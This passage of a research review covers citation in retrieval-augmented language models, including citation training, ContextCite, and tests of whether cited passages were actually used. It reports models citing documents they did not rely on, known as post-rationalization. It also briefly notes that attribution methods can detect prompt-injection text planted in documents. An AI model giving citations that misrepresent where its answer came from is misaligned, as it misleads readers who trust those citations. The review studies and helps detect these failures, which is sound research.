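Adding citations afterwards can also mean correcting citations a model has already written. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B to follow each claim with a document number and an exact quotation. It compared a plain prompt with two stricter methods. One allowed the model to write only words that continued a real quotation. The other let the model write freely, then replaced any inexact quotation with the closest match in the cited document.

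On ASQA, replacing inexact quotations raised Qwen's score for quoting the right evidence from 12.8 to 61.9, and restricting the words it could use raised the score to 55.1. Gemma's score rose from 12.4 to 41.8 with replacement and to 30.0 with restriction. But on biomedical questions, Gemma's score fell from 28.8 to about 21 with either method.

The gains on ASQA probably overstate the value of the repair. Qwen's score for citing the right document also rose, from 33.9 to 81.0, but replacing a quotation doesn't change which document the model cites, so something else must have differed between the runs.

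### Training at more than one size

Training a model to cite while writing avoids the extra step. In an early comparison, Qian and colleagues raised citation F1 on WebGLM-QA with this training from 36.8 to 79.4 for Llama 2 7B and from 37.8 to 81.2 for Llama 2 13B. Both sizes gained about equally on these questions, which were like those in the training data.

*C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a newer training method, replaces the model's internal representation of a marker such as "[2]" with the average representation of the words in passage 2, so that the marker carries some of the passage's meaning. Its reported citation F1 on ALCE is 5.8% higher than that of the previous best method. *SelfCite* (2025) reports that training an 8B model to improve its citations had little effect on the correctness of its answers.

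*REFACT* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to quote facts from the documents as they reason. The models first learned from examples, written by a stronger model, that quoted a fact only when a step needed it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for answering correctly and for quoting from the known evidence. It also rewarded them when another model could answer the question from the quotations alone, which discourages the incomplete evidence that models often give for multi-hop questions.

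| Model | Answer F1, before and after | Average length in tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.0, 55.3 | 969, 401 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0, 58.4 | 1,177, 677 |

These scores are for answers to questions about long documents. Jin and colleagues also report better citation F1 with fewer quoted facts. Training brought the 4B model close to the untrained 8B model, but both models' answers improved by almost the same amount, so the gap between the two sizes barely changed.

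## Does a correct citation show which passage the model used?

A correct citation does not necessarily show which passage the model used. The model can answer from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that happens to agree. The citation is correct, and a reader can use it to check the answer, but the model would have given the same answer without the passage.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *corroborative* attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from *contributive* attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to make it. Benchmarks such as ALCE and CiteControl measure only corroborative attribution. Worledge and colleagues mainly had training data in mind when they described contributive attribution, but later researchers also use the term for passages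 in the prompt.

In an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then cited a document that agreed. The text is identical in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the second case *post-rationalization*, and they call a citation *faithful* only if the document both supports the statement and influenced it. By this definition, citations that a separate search adds afterwards are unfaithful by design, even when they are accurate.

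### Removing passages

Researchers can't tell from the finished answer which passage the model used, so they change the input and see how the answer changes. The simplest change is to remove a passage. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 when it has all the passages. If the probability falls to 0.05 without passage 1, the answer depended on that passage. If it falls only to 0.90, the model can get the answer from its training or from another passage.

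Removing one passage at a time works poorly when two passages contain the same fact. Removing either one changes little, so both look unused. The method is also slow, because every passage or sentence needs its own run of the model.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random subsets of sentences instead. Let $v_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ stays in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and let $f(v)$ be the probability that the model then gives to its original statement. After a few dozen such runs, ContextCite fits a linear formula to the results:

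$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_dv_d.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$. The left side is the log-odds of the statement. Log-odds suit a linear formula better than a probability because they have no upper or lower limit. In the example above, removing passage 1 lowers the log-odds by 5.9 in the first case and by 0.7 in the second. Most statements depend on only a few sentences, so the fitting method pushes most weights to zero and needs only a few runs. In one 98-sentence text about Antarctica, 32 runs identified two sentences as mainly responsible for the answer.

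Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the statement fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite did at least as well as the alternatives, which included attention weights and text similarity. Attention weights came close for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini.

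### Planting the answer in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization by trying to get a model to cite the wrong document. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents with citations. The model first answered real search questions, using five passages for each. The researchers then added a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The added phrase alone doesn't support the answer, so a model that cites the altered document is probably matching words.

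The model repeated the original statement in 63–70% of cases. In those cases, it cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The abstract overstates this result by reporting a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. The 57% is how often the model cited the altered document in the condition most likely to produce that error, and doesn't estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. A relevant document may also have partly supported the answer before the researchers altered it, so the 12% is less ambiguous evidence of word matching. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they also assume adding the text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer.

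The test also detects a different fault from the one in the Berlin example. It finds citations to documents that don't support the statement. In the Berlin example, which is the harder case, the document supports the statement but the model didn't need it.

### Changing a fact in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether a model's answer came from the supplied passages or from its memory. They chose a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gives the false number must have used the passages, and one that repeats the original must have used its memory.

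When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967. But when they said the Seljuk Empire began in 1866, it answered 1037 and still cited two of the passages.

An early version of the test overstated how often models answer from memory. It changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

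The corrected results below come from 800 ASQA questions per model, about 70% of which had a number that the researchers could change.

| Model | Answers from memory (%) | 95% interval | Memory answers with a citation (%) | Other answers with a citation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2 | 0.6–2.6 | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5 | 4.5–9.3 | 44 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3 | 6.1–11.2 | 95 | 94 |
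| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 6.0–11.2 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3 | 10.4–16.9 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 | 12.6–19.4 | 94 | 98 |

The models with 3B or more parameters cited passages for nearly all the answers they gave from memory, about as often as for answers they took from the supplied passages. The presence of a citation is therefore almost no evidence of where the answer came from.

Abbas and colleagues also conclude that checking whether passages support an answer can't detect answers from memory. The argument is sound for ordinary passages, because a passage that agrees with the answer supports it whether or not the model used it. But their experiment is weaker evidence than they suggest. In one check, an entailment model compared Qwen2.5-7B's answers with the altered passages that Qwen had cited. When Qwen answered from memory, none of the passages it cited contained the number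 in its answer, so a good checker should have detected the mismatch. Instead, the entailment model gave those answers slightly higher support scores than the rest, seemingly because it failed to detect that the number was wrong.

ContextCite did no better, scoring 0.507 at telling the two kinds of answer apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the test included only 35 answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave from memory. Abbas and colleagues suggest that removing a passage weakens every possible answer at once, so it doesn't show which source the model would follow if the two disagreed.

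The best signal came from comparing a model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages. It averaged 0.79 across the six models, but it mostly detects whether a model can produce the number without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could do so for 220 of the disputed numbers, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. It was more likely to answer from memory for these 220 numbers (13.2%) than for the others (2.9%).

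### Do larger models cite from memory more often?

Within Qwen2.5, the share of answers that came from memory and had a citation rose with model size, at least up to 14B, from 0.2% at 0.5B to 11.9% at 14B. It rose partly because the two smallest models often left out citations. Answers from memory also became more common overall, but the clear difference is between the smallest models and the 14B model, and the intervals for 3B, 7B and 14B overlap. Model family matters at least as much as size, since Llama-3.1-8B answered from memory more often than Qwen2.5-14B, a model nearly twice its size.

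The rates also depend on how far the new date is from the true one. Moving it by two to five years gave 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for the 14B model, while moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3% and 17.6%. Some of these answers are therefore sensible rejections of an absurd date, which a model can only make if it has learned roughly what the right date is.

In about a quarter of its cases, the 14B model also gave the false date with a warning that the source seemed wrong. The smaller Qwen models almost never did this. Asked when *Jersey Shore* last aired, the 14B model gave the passages' date of 2029 and added that this could be an error. Abbas and colleagues count such answers as coming from the passages, which is reasonable, but leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

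*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study that didn't involve citations. The researchers gave 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Larger models gave the memorized answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory. A simple reason is that small models have memorized fewer facts. When nothing in the prompt contradicted the facts, the smallest Pythia model tested recalled 13% of them and the largest recalled 53%.

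Besides model size, training and the wording of the question also affected how much models relied on memory. The training that turns base models into chat models lowered this reliance by an average of 13 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 21 points in one version of Ministral 3. Rewording the question could change it by 80 points or more in the same model. Developers may therefore be able to reduce reliance on memory more through training and prompts than by choosing a smaller model.

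Both studies test cases where the prompt contradicts the model's memory. Nobody has measured whether larger models rely less on a supplied passage when it agrees with what they already know, as it often does in ordinary use. The largest current models are also untested. The substitution test needs only a model's written answers, so researchers could run it on closed models too.

### Remembered facts and citation quality

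If models rely on memory, their citations might be worse for facts they already know. Buchmann and Gurevych expected this effect and tested for it in CiteControl. For RepliQA and MuSiQue, they asked each question without passages and measured the word overlap (F1) between the model's answer and the correct one. They treated the fact as memorized if F1 was above 0.7 and as new if it was below 0.3, and dropped the cases in between. For the yes/no questions, they compared the original set, BoolQ, with CiteControl's version, which uses invented names. As intended, the renaming made the questions harder to answer from memory. Without passages, GPT-5.2 answered 83.3% of the original questions correctly but only 45.2% of the renamed ones.

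Memorized facts helped some models and hurt others on RepliQA and the yes/no questions. On MuSiQue, the multi-hop set, models were better at citing the needed passages when they already knew the answer.

Buchmann and Gurevych don't explain the MuSiQue result. Perhaps a model that already knows how the facts connect can recognize the early passages in a chain, which models otherwise tend to leave out. Or the questions that models can answer from memory may be easier, with shorter chains or better-known subjects. The RepliQA result is also hard to interpret, because people wrote the documents specially for that dataset, so some of the "memorized" answers may be lucky guesses.

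This is consistent with the results of Abbas and colleagues, because knowing the answer could help a model find the needed passages while also making it less dependent on them.

### Changing the citations but not the answer

If a model cites the passage that it used, something that changes its citations should usually change its answers too. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, reports an experiment in which citations changed without a corresponding change in answers. Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 answered 500 questions from each of two datasets, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. Only one of the documents supplied for each question contained the answer. Either that document was the human-written original and the others were Llama 3's rewrites, or it was a rewrite and the others were originals. Each document was labelled as written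 by a "Human" or an "LLM", and the experiment compared true labels with swapped ones while keeping the text the same.

All three models cited the relevant document more often when it had the human label and the others had the LLM label. The table gives the gain over the opposite labelling, in percentage points. Each range covers the two arrangements of originals and rewrites.

| Model | Natural Questions, precision | Natural Questions, recall | MS MARCO, precision | MS MARCO, recall |
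|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.4–10.6 | 7.6–9.6 | 8.0–9.5 | 12.4–13.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.8–15.1 | 8.0–8.6 | 15.1–15.6 | 16.4–18.2 |
| GPT-4 | 5.8–6.2 | 7.2–7.6 | 5.4–6.1 | 9.0–10.8 |

GPT-4 had the smallest bias on every measure, but its size is unknown and it differs from the other two models in many other ways. The bias also appeared when Abolghasemi labelled the original documents without rewriting them, so it comes from the labels rather than from differences in style.

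On Natural Questions, swapping the labels changed citation recall by 7 to 10 points but the share of correct answers by less than 3 points. A model may therefore give the same correct answer but cite a different document because of a one-word label. Some of those answers could have come from memory, since the questions are mostly about well-known facts.

Citing and answering also seem to be partly separate processes inside a model. Van Dort and Heuss identified the components of Llama-3.1-8B that most affected whether it added a citation. When they strengthened those components' output by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had left out, with almost no effect on its answers. The model's internal representation of the answer had less influence on whether it cited than they had expected. They tested only this model on short factual questions, and a partly separate citation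 process can still pick the passage the model used.

### When the difference matters to a reader

A reader who only wants to check a statement doesn't need to know where the model got it. If the cited passage says that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037, it is equally good evidence whether the model got the date from the passage or from its training.

Whether the model used the cited passage matters more when the documents are newer than the model's training. Asked about a revised medical guideline, a model that answers from memory may give the old advice and cite the new text. Readers will notice the mismatch only if they open the passage instead of trusting the citation. Wallat and colleagues worry most about fields such as law and medicine, where the source may be too technical for the reader to judge.

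Selective citing is harder to notice. Suppose three passages conflict on a drug's side effects, and the model bases its answer on what it learned in training. It can cite the one passage that agrees with that answer and ignore the other two. The citation would pass a check of whether the passage supports the answer, but the reader wouldn't learn from the answer that the passages conflict.

Developers tracing an error also need to know which passage the model used. If the model misread a passage, a search for supporting text finds nothing, but a contributive method can identify the misread passage. Contributive methods can also find hidden instructions that an attacker plants in a document. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source in more than 95% of the attacks that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried.

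The two kinds of attribution can also be combined. If the sentences that most influenced a statement don't support it, the statement is more likely to be wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this to have Llama-3-8B check its own answers, and it was better at identifying the correct ones when given only the most influential sentences than when given the whole text.
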